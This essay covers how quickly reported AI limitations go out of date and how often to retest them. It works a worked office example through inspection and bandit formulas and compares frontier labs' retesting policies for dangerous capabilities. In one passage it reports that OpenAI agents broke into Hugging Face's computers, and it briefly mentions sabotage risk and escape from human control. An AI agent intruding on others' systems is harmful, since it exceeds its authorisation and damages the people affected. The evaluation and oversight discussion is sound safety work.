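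None of this shows how much a 2026 model would help. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology software that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. There appears to be no published repeat of the trial with 2026 models. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat found a fivefold benefit from models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

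The trial does not prove that today's AI cannot help novices in a laboratory. Newer models may still not have solved the problem, since some of the difficulty lay in handling equipment and in knowing what to ask.

### Does an old model make a finding false?

A defender of the published research can object that an experiment with GPT-4o still correctly describes GPT-4o. None of the three audits reran any studies on a newer model, so none shows that any conclusion would change. Gringras and Salahshoor accept that a finding is not less true because the model tested is behind the frontier.

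The old model may also be the right one to test. A hospital that has approved one product, or can afford only a cheap one, needs evidence about that product, and a study of the best model could mislead it. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their comparison using only models within a limited price range, but they lacked the historical prices, so how much of the gap would remain is unknown.

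The objection is strongest for studies that report success. If a two-year-old model could do a task, its successors probably can too, with occasional regressions. A reported failure is weaker evidence about newer models, because they may have improved. Papers with positive and negative conclusions lag about equally far behind the newest models, but the lag weakens the negative conclusions more.

The 12-month half-life suggested earlier for software tasks allows a rough guess at what share of reported limitations are out of date. If it applied here, about 41% of the limitations that held for a model at its release would be gone from the best models 281 days later, the median age in Iacono's collection. The rate for medical or legal questions could be very different. To replace this guess with a measurement, researchers would need to rerun a large sample of published failures, which they could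 draw from the papers listed in the audits.

Until then, the office worker can treat an old failure reported in a journal much like one she found herself. Peer review makes it more likely that the researchers ran and marked the test properly, but newer models may still pass it.

### Dated claims

All three audits recommend that researchers describe what they tested more precisely. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items. They include the exact model version, the dates of testing, the reasoning setting, the tools, the prompts and the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. Three items are essential, and a journal would reject a paper without them:

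- the exact model version
- whether the paper makes a claim about the best models, the ones in ordinary use or one particular tier
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

This would take about two sentences in most papers. The test date isn't one of the three essential items, even though missing dates are the main reason the audit's own estimate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points. A separate version of the checklist makes the date essential, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two. Papers also omit the date more often than the model version. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version but only 50.9% gave the query date.

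Bin Tareaf and colleagues point out that reporting guidelines for medical AI already require authors to identify the model. Yet only half of the randomised trials that named a model family gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract. Some of the others probably gave it in the full text, which the audit didn't cover, but many readers stop at the abstract.

Iacono also proposes steps to take after testing. When a journal accepts a paper, the authors would add a short note listing the models released since their tests and the conclusions those models might affect. For an important claim that is likely to change, they would also choose a small set of cases in advance, run them on a successor model, and publish the new results beside the original ones. Nobody has yet checked how well such a small set predicts the result of a full rerun.

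His simplest proposal is that authors write that a named snapshot, run on a given date in a given configuration, achieved a given score, instead of writing that "LLMs achieve" it. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title. Active Site, which ran the trial, was less careful in the title of its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, although the text specifies mid-2025 models.

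In this style, the trial's main result would read: "Between June and August 2025, 4 of 77 novices with access to models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet." This sentence will still be true in ten years, though it is longer than "AI doesn't help novices in the lab".

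## How long should one wait before testing again?

The office worker now has good reason to think that the failures she saw in her old test, and the ones she reads about in journals, may be out of date, but she still has to decide when to test again. Testing every week may take more time than the product could save her, but if she never tests again, she may keep matching payments by hand for years after the product could have done it.

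The best waiting time depends on three quantities. The first is c, the cost of a test, including the value of the user's time. The second is b, the amount she would save each month by using an ability she hasn't noticed. The third is λ, the hazard rate at which limitations end, which she can estimate from earlier retests of similar tasks.

Suppose she tests every T months until the product succeeds, and a test always finds the ability if it is there. The limitation lasts 1/λ months on average, so she makes about 1/(λT) tests, which cost c/(λT). The ability could appear at any point between two tests, so on average she finds it half an interval late, which costs bT/2:

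total cost ≈ c/(λT) + bT/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of testing and raises the cost of delay. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(λb))

Suppose a proper test takes her two and a half hours, her time costs $40 an hour, and a reliable list would save her ten hours a month. Then c is $100 and b is $400 a month. If half of these limitations disappear within 12 months, λ is 0.058 a month, and she should test about every 2.9 months.

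| Months between tests | Average number of tests | Average delay in months | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 0.5 | $1,984 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 1.0 | $1,324 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 1.5 | $1,246 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.1 | $1,316 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | $1,611 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 6.7 | $2,875 |

She doesn't need to hit the best interval exactly, since any interval from two to four months costs at most 7% more than the minimum. Testing every month is worse than testing every six months.

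### What maintenance engineers worked out

This calculation comes from machine maintenance. A hospital's backup generator can break without anyone noticing until someone checks it, so engineers want to know how often to check. The arithmetic is the same for the office worker, who is checking whether something has started working rather than whether it has broken.

In 1963, the mathematicians Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a way to schedule checks on a machine that minimises the cost of checking plus the cost of undetected failure. They assumed that a check takes no time, never gives a wrong result and doesn't affect the machine. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call this the most famous solution to the problem.

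If the hazard rate is constant, the best interval is constant too. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (2005), gives the exact cost. Leaving out the price of replacing the machine, it is:

total cost = (c + bT) / (1 − e^(−λT)) − b/λ

With x = λT, this is smallest when:

e^x − 1 − x = λc/b

When x is small, the left side is close to x²/2, and solving for T gives the square-root formula. Nakagawa points out that the classical rule for how often a business should reorder stock has the same form, with the cost of placing an order instead of the cost of a test.

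For the $100 test, the square-root formula and the exact condition both give 2.9 months, but they differ for expensive tests. If the firm's technician charges $2,500 to run the old and new models in both wrappers, the formula gives 14.7 months and the exact condition about 13. Over such a long interval, the ability is more likely to appear early than late, so the average delay is more than half the interval.

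All this assumes she will need the reconciliation indefinitely. If her firm will close the account in four months, a $100 retest isn't worth making. The best time for a single test would be about halfway through, when there would be an 11% chance that the limitation had ended. Success would save her two months of matching, so the expected saving is only $87. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, derives a similar condition for generators, under which the cheapest policy is never to check.

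The hazard rate may also change over time. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) handles this by letting the number of checks per month vary smoothly. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the best number of tests per month is √(b × h(t) / (2c)), so it doubles when the hazard rate quadruples.

In the earlier example with equal shares of 6-month and 36-month half-lives, each failed retest lowers the office worker's estimate of λ, so her best interval grows from 2.7 months at the start to 3.4 after a year of failures and 4.2 after two. For a software task slightly beyond what current models can do, the hazard rate may be rising, in which case the intervals should get shorter.

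She would gain little by working out such a schedule exactly. Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal schedule for one kind of machine with three simpler approximations. The approximations put the first check at 114 to 131 units of time, but all cost less than half a percent more than the optimum.

Once the product does work, the firm faces the engineers' original problem, because a later update may break it. Suppose that half of working tasks break within 24 months, that an unnoticed fault costs the firm $2,000 a month, and that testing the product on one old month with a known answer costs $20. The formula then gives a check about every 25 days. A working task may need more frequent checks than a failing one, since relying on a wrong list can cost more than missing a right one.

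### Tests that miss an ability

A model that can do the reconciliation may still fail on the day of the test. Let s be the probability that one test detects an ability that is there, and suppose that each test has the same independent chance. The first test after the ability appears comes half an interval later on average. Detecting it takes 1/s tests on average, which adds 1/s − 1 further intervals. The average delay is therefore T × (1/s − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

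T = √(c / (λb(1/s − 1/2)))

If s is 1, this is the original formula. If s is 0.5, the office worker's interval falls from 2.9 months to about 1.7. Kaio and Osaki derive an equivalent formula for machine checks that sometimes miss a fault. The office worker should write a new prompt for each test to keep the tests close to independent.

A more thorough test is often better value than a more frequent one. In the earlier example, one new prompt detected the ability 46% of the time, while five prompts by different people would detect it 95% of the time. If the five-prompt test costs $200, her best interval is about four months, with an expected total cost of about $1,900. A $100 test that detects the ability half the time has an expected total cost of about $2,200 at its own best interval.

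Kaio and Osaki also found that when checks can miss a fault, the wait before the first check should be longer than the later waits. In one of their examples, where checks miss 10% of faults, the first wait is 15.1 units of time and the later ones are 13.4. The first wait is longer because the machine is known to be working at the start, but after a check that finds nothing, it may already be broken.

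The office worker starts with less certainty, because her five failures with one prompt left a 19% chance that the model could already do the task. She should try a few new prompts right away, and start counting the months only if those fail too.

### Waiting for a release instead of a date

So far we have assumed that the ability could appear on any day. If the product's maker changes it only through dated releases, the ability can appear only on a release date, so when to retest depends more on which releases have come out than on how much time has passed.

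If there is a release every two months and, as before, half of limitations end within a year, each release has about an 11% chance of ending the limitation. If the office worker tests every release on the day it comes out, she makes 9.2 tests on average, which cost $917, and loses nothing to delay. If she tests every second release, she spends $485 on tests, but the ability goes unnoticed for a little over a month on average, which costs $423. The total is $908, almost the same as for testing every release. Testing every third release costs more, about $1,203.

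A test between releases is wasted, because it repeats the last test on the same system. If she tested every month, she would spend $1,733 and would not find the ability any sooner. If she suspects that the last test missed something, she should make the extra tries on the day of the next release, when a success would be most useful. Testing each release once, a month after it comes out, costs $400 more in total than testing on release day.

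Maintenance engineers have a similar objection to fixed dates. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) warns that many inspections at fixed intervals are unnecessary, and instead sets each inspection date using current information about the machine's condition.

A similar calculation shows whether a particular release is worth testing. Let p be the probability that the ability is now there, and D the number of months until the next release, which she will test in any case. Testing now saves bD if the product succeeds, and costs an extra c if it fails. She should therefore test now if:

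p / (1 − p) > c / (bD)

If each release has an 11% chance of ending the limitation, she should pay at most $98 for a test. Her test costs $100, almost exactly that limit, which is why the two schedules cost nearly the same. A test is worth up to $343 after a major new model with a 30% chance of ending the limitation, but only $42 after a minor update with a 5% chance. If she skips an ordinary release, the probability that the limitation has ended rises to 21% by the next one, and she should then pay up to $208.

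Two months is a realistic gap for someone willing to switch to whichever model is best. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 had led for roughly a year before that. Someone who tested each new leader would have waited through most of 2023 and then tested often, without having to recalculate λ. A user tied to one product will usually see fewer important releases. Makers also change products without announcing it, so occasional scheduled tests still have some value.

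### Testing several tasks together

Part of the cost of a test doesn't depend on how many tasks it covers. The office worker has to find out what has changed, check the settings and set aside the time whether she tries one task or twelve. Suppose this accounts for $60 of the $100 it costs her to test one task, and the task itself accounts for the other $40. Testing twelve tasks together then costs $540, or $45 each, compared with $1,200 if she tests them on separate occasions. At $45 a task, the best interval falls from 2.9 months to about two, so the firm learns about new abilities sooner.

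Tasks that failed for the same reason are likely to start working at the same time. If the product can now run code, one success on a long spreadsheet is a reason to retry every other task that failed because the product couldn't run code. Testing the tasks together also gives the firm a better estimate of λ, because it shows what share of a fixed list of tasks has changed over the same period.

### Choosing among several tools

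A firm may have several chatbots to choose from, and time it spends testing one can't be spent testing the others. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play earns something and gives the gambler information about that machine. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that looks best so far and others that may be better.

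In the classic version, a machine doesn't change while nobody plays it. Niño-Mora (2023) recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* how Gittins and Jones found a simple solution for the case where later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The gambler calculates a score for each machine from that machine alone and always plays the one with the highest score.

But chatbots change even when nobody in the firm is using them. In the late 1980s, Peter Whittle introduced "restless" bandits to describe options that change when left alone. No rule of this simple kind is optimal for restless bandits in general. Finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists consider stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

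Whittle's practical substitute again gives each option a separate score. The score is the payment for leaving the option alone that would make the gambler indifferent between trying it and not. In *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007), it depends on the option's state when the gambler last observed it and how long ago that was. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Restless Bandits with Imperfect Observations* (2021) covers options whose state the gambler can misread, as happens when a test misses an ability.

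A firm can use a cruder score that covers only the next test, multiplying the chance that a rejected tool now works by what the tool would save each month. Suppose tool A failed three months ago, its limitations have a half-life of 12 months, and it would save $400 a month. Its score is 16% of $400, or $64. Tool B failed a year ago, its limitations have a half-life of 36 months, and it would save $250 a month. Its score is 21% of $250, or about $52. If both tests cost the same, the firm should test A first, although B is more likely to work.

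Once one tool works, testing the others is worth less. If A does the reconciliation, finding out that B can do it too is worth only the difference in price or quality. If that difference is $40 a month instead of $400, the best interval for testing B rises from 2.9 to 8.5 months.

A different approach suits a firm that has many small tasks and can learn from ordinary use. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, study options whose average payout stays constant for a while and then changes abruptly at an unknown time, which is roughly how releases work. For each new task, their sliding-window method picks the option with the highest value of:

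recent average + B√(ξ × log(min(t, τ)) / N)

The method uses only the last τ tasks. N is how many of those tasks went to this option, t is the number of tasks so far, B is the largest possible reward and ξ is a constant. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it grows as N falls. Once a rejected tool's old failures have all left the window, N is zero, the bonus becomes infinite, and the method tries the tool again. A firm with 50 tasks a month and a window of 300 would retry each rejected tool at least about once every six months.

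Garivier and Moulines prove that methods with the best long-run guarantees for unchanging options can do badly once the options change. Such a method tries options that have done poorly less and less often, so it can take a very long time to detect that one of them has become the best. The window prevents this, but the firm has to keep sending some real tasks to tools that will fail.

*Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) contrasts windows and discounts, which drop or down-weight old results at a fixed rate, with methods that look for signs of a change. The second approach is weak for a tool the firm has stopped using, because there are no new results in which to detect a change. The firm can instead treat a release announcement as the sign of a change, which takes very little effort.

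### How much a wrong guess matters

λ is usually a guess, and b is often not much better. The office worker may not know how many hours a reliable list would save until she has one. Fortunately, both are under a square root, so a tenfold error changes the interval only about threefold. In the table below, the true values are those of the original example, and the tester uses the interval that the wrong value recommends.

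| Mistake | Interval used | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 months | $1,245 |
| λ ten times too high | 0.9 months | $2,250 |
| λ ten times too low | 9.2 months | $2,250 |
| b ten times too high | 0.9 months | $2,110 |
| b ten times too low | 8.5 months | $2,100 |

If the estimate of λ is off by a factor of ten, the total cost less than doubles. An error that large would mean believing that half of limitations end within five weeks, or within ten years, when the true figure is one year.

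Ordinary uncertainty about the half-life does less harm. The firm's record of twelve bookkeeping tasks left the half-life anywhere between 5 and 38 months, but the best interval only varies from 1.8 months at one end of that range to 5.2 at the other. Testing every three months is therefore reasonable across the whole range.

### When the ability is dangerous

This tolerance of errors disappears when people fear the ability. The office worker loses $400 a month if she overlooks a useful ability, but if a government overlooks a model's ability to help someone attack a power grid, the loss could be enormous and arrive all at once, and nobody can estimate it to within a factor of ten. Suppose a serious evaluation costs $100,000 and the expected harm is $40 million a month. The formula then gives an interval of nine days between tests. If the harm is ten times smaller, the interval is about a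 month, and if it is ten times larger, about three days.

Engineers with a similar problem often set a limit on the risk instead. For the hospital generator, Nakagawa's 1980 paper finds the longest interval that keeps the chance of a dead generator during a power cut below a chosen level. The US Federal Railroad Administration has published a procedure for choosing inspection intervals so that, with a stated confidence, no more than a given percentage of the units in service have failed.

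*Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* requires the probability of failure to stay below the limit right up to the next inspection. If ε is the limit, the hazard rate is constant and tests never miss, the longest acceptable interval is:

T = −ln(1 − ε) / λ

This gives an interval of 27 days with λ at 0.058 a month and a limit of 5%, or about 5 days with a limit of 1%. The formula doesn't include the cost of a test, and nobody has to estimate the cost of a disaster. But λ is no longer under a square root, so a tenfold error in λ changes the interval tenfold. If limitations really end ten times faster than expected, someone who tests every 27 days has a 40% chance of an undetected dangerous ability by the end of each interval, instead of the intended 5%.

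A developer can avoid much of this wait by testing each new version before anyone outside the company can use it, but the tests can still miss abilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem. It ranks abilities on a single scale of danger and estimates a system's level as the highest one that any test detects. In the model, a system never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

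If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, the chance that a system gets a distance d past a danger threshold undetected is e^(−rd). With r equal to 1, a system has a 37% chance of getting one unit past the threshold undetected and a 5% chance of getting three units past. The units measure AI progress, not time, so when progress is faster, a system covers the same distance in fewer months, which leaves less time to react.

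More frequent testing doesn't help if the necessary tests don't exist. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to the estimated current level of ability and tests for much more dangerous abilities. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how far the estimate can fall behind if progress is faster than expected. Bova and colleagues' results come from simulations that assume how sensitive each test is, and they acknowledge that this will usually be hard to measure for real tests.

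## What retesting schedules are in use, and how does one set one's own?

AI companies already have written rules about how long they may rely on a model's failure in a test. Before a release, they test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. If the model fails, the company can release it with its ordinary safeguards. But that result can go out of date, and the company is then relying on a limitation that no longer exists.

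### Anthropic's first schedule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power, so a fourfold increase means the model improved as much as it would have with four times the computing power.

Anthropic struggled to keep to its three-month schedule. Its tests in 2024 finished three days late, and some lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several tries, according to a review on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the shorter schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better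 methods. This explanation is plausible, though it would also suit a company that wanted to test less. In the office worker's case too, a thorough test every four months was more useful than a weak one more often.

Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), sets out the six-month schedule in detail. Anthropic first made a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. Either of two things counted:

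- a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured by automated tests in the risky subjects
- six months' worth of further training and better elicitation, including better prompts and agent software

If neither condition applied, Anthropic required no further testing, so the old negative result stood. If either did, Anthropic aimed to finish a thorough assessment within about a month.

The second trigger applied to existing models as well as new ones. People keep finding better ways to use a model, so a past failure can become outdated even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic used elapsed time to measure this progress only because it had no better measure.

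Each new model was compared with the last one tested thoroughly, not with the previous release, so a series of small upgrades would eventually lead to a new test. The office worker can use the same rule. If each minor update has a 5% chance of removing the model's limitation, a single update doesn't justify her $100 test, but after three updates the chance is 14%, which is enough to justify it.

### From test dates to report dates

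Anthropic dropped both triggers in February 2026. Since version 3.0, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required a new Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, the company publishes its evidence about the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead.

Under the version that took effect in July 2026, two events require an extra analysis between reports. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is a finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of speeding up AI research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

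Each report has to cover all publicly available models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A report published on 1 August could therefore describe models as they stood on 2 July. If the next report appears on 1 February, readers on 31 January are relying on evidence that is 213 days old, unless one of the two events has happened since.

The new rules are vaguer than the old ones. "Significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic decides when a model qualifies. The timing rules also no longer mention better prompts or tools. But the old fourfold trigger was less exact than it looked, since Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

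The policy does not require Anthropic to rerun every test for every report, and the company expects to analyse similar models together. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published six months after the February one, has a long chapter on misaligned behaviour that concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model and covers the others in about a page. Using old evidence this way is sensible if the other models are weaker, and the chapter's listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

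### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, also set a numerical threshold, calling for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The April 2025 version replaced this with a list of events, including a new frontier model, an agent that substantially advances the frontier, an unexpectedly large improvement in a minor update, and a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to train it further. OpenAI can continue to use an old assessment as long as it still reasonably applies.

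OpenAI uses the best available agent software in these tests and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It watches for better elicitation methods and may adjust its assessments, but it has no deadline for retesting an unchanged model.

In 2026 OpenAI began to test models earlier in their development. After its agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. By November it was evaluating models and safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This schedule ties retesting to wider access, which makes sense because an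 undetected ability can do more harm when more people can use it.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra also changed with further testing. On 7 August 2026, the company thought Astra might have reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it had concluded that Astra did meet that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A schedule based only on releases would not have included a retest in those 25 days, because Astra was not yet on sale.

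Google DeepMind made a similar change to its schedule. The May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The September 2025 version instead requires a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released to outside users. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

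Companies can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of the company's own rules to the code and to Californian law.

The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at points the company chooses in advance. A company must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because the model has had more training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will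 replace it within a month.

| Rules | What prompts a new assessment | Longest interval | Do better tools or prompts count? | Can an old negative result be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | About six months | Yes | Yes, until either trigger |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Six months between reports | Not named as a trigger | Yes, if the analysis still holds |
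| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model or a significant change in use | None | Yes, if the change is significant | Yes, while it reasonably applies |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a materially better version | None | Not named as a trigger | Yes, for versions that are not materially better |
| EU code, July 2025 | Market release, or doubt about the earlier grounds | Six months for top models, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, if the model and the grounds are unchanged |

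None of these companies now uses a compute multiple as its main trigger, relying instead on its own judgement that something important has changed. This is reasonable when the change is obvious, such as a new flagship model, but less so when it is gradual or comes from outside the company, as when users discover a better way to prompt an old model. A fixed maximum interval protects against missing that kind of change, and only Anthropic's policy and the EU code still have one.

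### How much room to leave

A company can also allow in advance for improvements that come after a test. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model counted as safely below a danger threshold only if it would still be below it with six times the effective compute. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, so the buffer left a further factor of 1.5 for anything the tests had missed.

Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one subject were not designed to establish this buffer and that nobody could predict it with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the number with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect results. Version 2.2 also left a margin in case someone stole a model and improved it in the months after testing.

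The margin depends on the testing schedule, as an example with time horizons shows. Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours, meaning it can complete tasks that take a skilled person that long, and that horizons double every four months. If the company tests every six months, the horizon can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the company should act when a test finds a horizon of about 14 hours. If it tests every three months, it can wait until about 24 hours. If it tests every six months but horizons double every 89 days, it should act at about 10 hours.

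This calculation assumes steady progress, but a single change of harness can raise scores much more than a few months of progress would, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The EU code also calls for companies to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, but doesn't specify its size.

The office worker doesn't need this kind of margin, because if her product becomes able to match payments a month before she notices, she loses only some time.

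### What independent evaluators do

Outside organisations mostly test new models around the time of release and seldom retest old ones. METR follows this pattern when it measures time horizons. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also specified how long its conclusion should hold, which few published negative results do. It judged that, barring a major breakthrough, neither that model nor OpenAI's further development over the next six months was likely to cause a catastrophe through runaway self-improvement or by escaping human control.

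The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before public release. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside the earlier version and two OpenAI models. Testing old and new models together keeps the tasks and the harness the same. But it costs more, and an evaluator with a week of access to an unreleased model will usually want to spend that time on the new model.

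Epoch AI's Capabilities Index reduces the need for reruns, since it can be used to compare models that took different tests. But it doesn't show whether a newer model can do the particular task that an older one failed.

Evaluators also have to replace tests that have become too easy, as METR did in its November 2026 update. They often stop running the old tests when they do this, so the published scores are no longer updated. Someone who looks up an old benchmark should therefore check when the newest model on its leaderboard was released, because the scores only show what AI could do at that time.

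### Fixed versions and floating names

A tester can repeat an old experiment exactly only if the old model is still available. Developers who use an API can usually request either a dated snapshot or a floating name, which refers to whichever version the provider currently prefers. Google's documentation describes names ending in "latest" that switch to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email.

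A program that uses a floating model name may start to behave differently even if its owner changes nothing. A fixed name avoids this, although faults in the provider's servers can still affect the answers, as Anthropic's customers found in 2025. It makes sense for a firm to use a fixed version and try each new version on its test cases before switching.

Providers eventually retire fixed versions of their models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public one. The office worker's best interval between tests was almost three months, so a provider could announce and complete a retirement between two of her tests. A retirement notice should therefore prompt an extra test, before the retirement makes the four-cell test impossible.

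App users get less warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later, while leaving the API unchanged.

Anthropic also promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could rerun an old test on those models years later. Outsiders could do so only if Anthropic gave them access.

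### A list of failures

The programmer and security researcher Nicholas Carlini keeps one of the best public examples of a personal test set. In February 2024 he published nearly 100 tests based on questions he had asked language models while working, such as converting a program from one language to another or explaining obscure code. A script sends each question to a model, runs any code it returns and checks the result. GPT-4 passed about half of them at the time.

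Carlini used unpolished prompts because he wanted to know whether a model would help him when he typed a question as he normally would. The failures he recorded are good evidence about that, but weaker evidence about what the models could have done with better prompts. But once he had written the checks, he could try a new model with little effort and see which tasks had started to work.

Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who writes One Useful Thing, has a less formal method. Since 2022 he has asked successive image and video generators for an otter using wifi on an aeroplane. The improvement is easy to see, but a good result on a single well-known request could come from luck or from the developer knowing about the test, so a private list of real tasks is more useful.

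The office worker can keep hers in a spreadsheet. This is what the entry for the failed reconciliation might look like:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 October 2025 |
| Configuration | Chat app, paid plan, model name copied from the menu, reasoning on high, no code tool |
| Input | September bank statement, September ledger and the exact prompt, saved in one folder |
| Expected answer | 14 payments that appear in only one file, listed by hand |
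| Result | Five tries with one prompt; every list omitted between three and six payments |
| Suspected cause | The model compared long lists by reading them |
| What would justify an early retest | The app can run code on uploaded files |
| Last tested and next due | 12 October 2025; 12 January 2026 |

The expected answer matters most, because it takes the longest to recreate. Without it she would have to reconcile September again before she could mark a new attempt. She should also save the wrong answers, since a later reader may find that they were marked incorrectly. If the files contain customers' names, she should replace the names before testing a product that the firm hasn't approved for confidential data.

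The suspected cause is a guess, but it helps her judge which product announcements justify a retest. She has good reason to repeat this test right away if an update lets the app run code, but not if it only adds new voices. If the guess turns out to be wrong, she can correct the entry after the next attempt.

### Four reasons to test again

She should retest after a major model release, and after a change in the wrapper that might remove the suspected cause. She also needs a maximum interval between tests, because products change without notice and she won't read every announcement. The formula in the previous section gives a starting point for that interval.

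Release dates have recently become a less regular signal for when to retest. OpenAI says its new requirements slow the pace of releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security work caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Someone who tests Claude only after major releases might therefore go a long time without testing. That could be a mistake with an app, because the company can still add tools or change the instructions around an existing model.

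The fourth reason to test ahead of schedule is a pending decision that depends on the old result. Suppose her firm is about to sign a three-year contract for reconciliation software at $150 a month, or $5,400 in total. If there is at least a 2% chance that the chatbot can now do the job, a $100 test is worth running before the firm signs, even if the next scheduled test is only six weeks away.

### Running the retest

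She should start with the saved case and at least one fresh variant, such as another month she has already reconciled by hand. An app with a memory may have stored her corrections from last time, so even if her files are private, it may have improved only on the saved case. She should turn memory off and start a new conversation for each try.

She can avoid most of the work by starting with three tries, each with a newly written prompt, and stopping if all three fail badly. Under the earlier assumptions about good and poor prompts, this would miss a model that can do the task about 16% of the time, which is acceptable if she will test again in a few months. Before a major decision, she should try more prompts.

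If something works, she goes on to the full test, with a pass mark written down beforehand. Suppose the mark is four right answers out of five. A product that is right half the time would have a 19% chance of passing, and one that is right 90% of the time would have a 92% chance. If she lowers the pass mark to three after seeing three right answers, the weaker product's chance of passing rises from 19% to 50%.

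If the product passes the old case and fails the fresh one, she should record a failure. If it fails the old case and passes the fresh one, she should check the expected answer in the old files before attributing the failure to the model.

### Three tasks, three schedules

The table applies this to three tasks at her firm. The amounts are invented, but the intervals follow from them.

| | Payment reminders | Monthly reconciliation | Annual tax return |
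|---|---|---|---|
| Old failure | Emails mentioned a late fee the firm doesn't charge | Lists omitted payments | Draft claimed expenses the rules don't allow |
| Cost of a test | $4 | $100 | $1,500, mostly an accountant's time |
| Saving if it works | $60 a month | $400 a month | $3,000 a year |
| Assumed half-life of the failure | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Longest wait | 6 weeks | 3 months | 2 years |
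| Earlier retest | Any new model in the app | A major release, or a new tool for running code | A large rise in published scores on tax work, before the accountant's contract is renewed |
| Test | Five emails, two of them about new customers | The saved month and four other months | Three past returns |
| Pass mark | Four need only light editing | All five lists complete | No error that changes the tax due |
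| After a pass | Use it, and read each email before sending | Check by hand for two more months, then test a known month regularly | Use it for first drafts that the accountant checks |

She hardly needs a schedule for testing the reminders. She can ask the model to draft one whenever she has a reminder to write, and a bad draft wastes only a minute.

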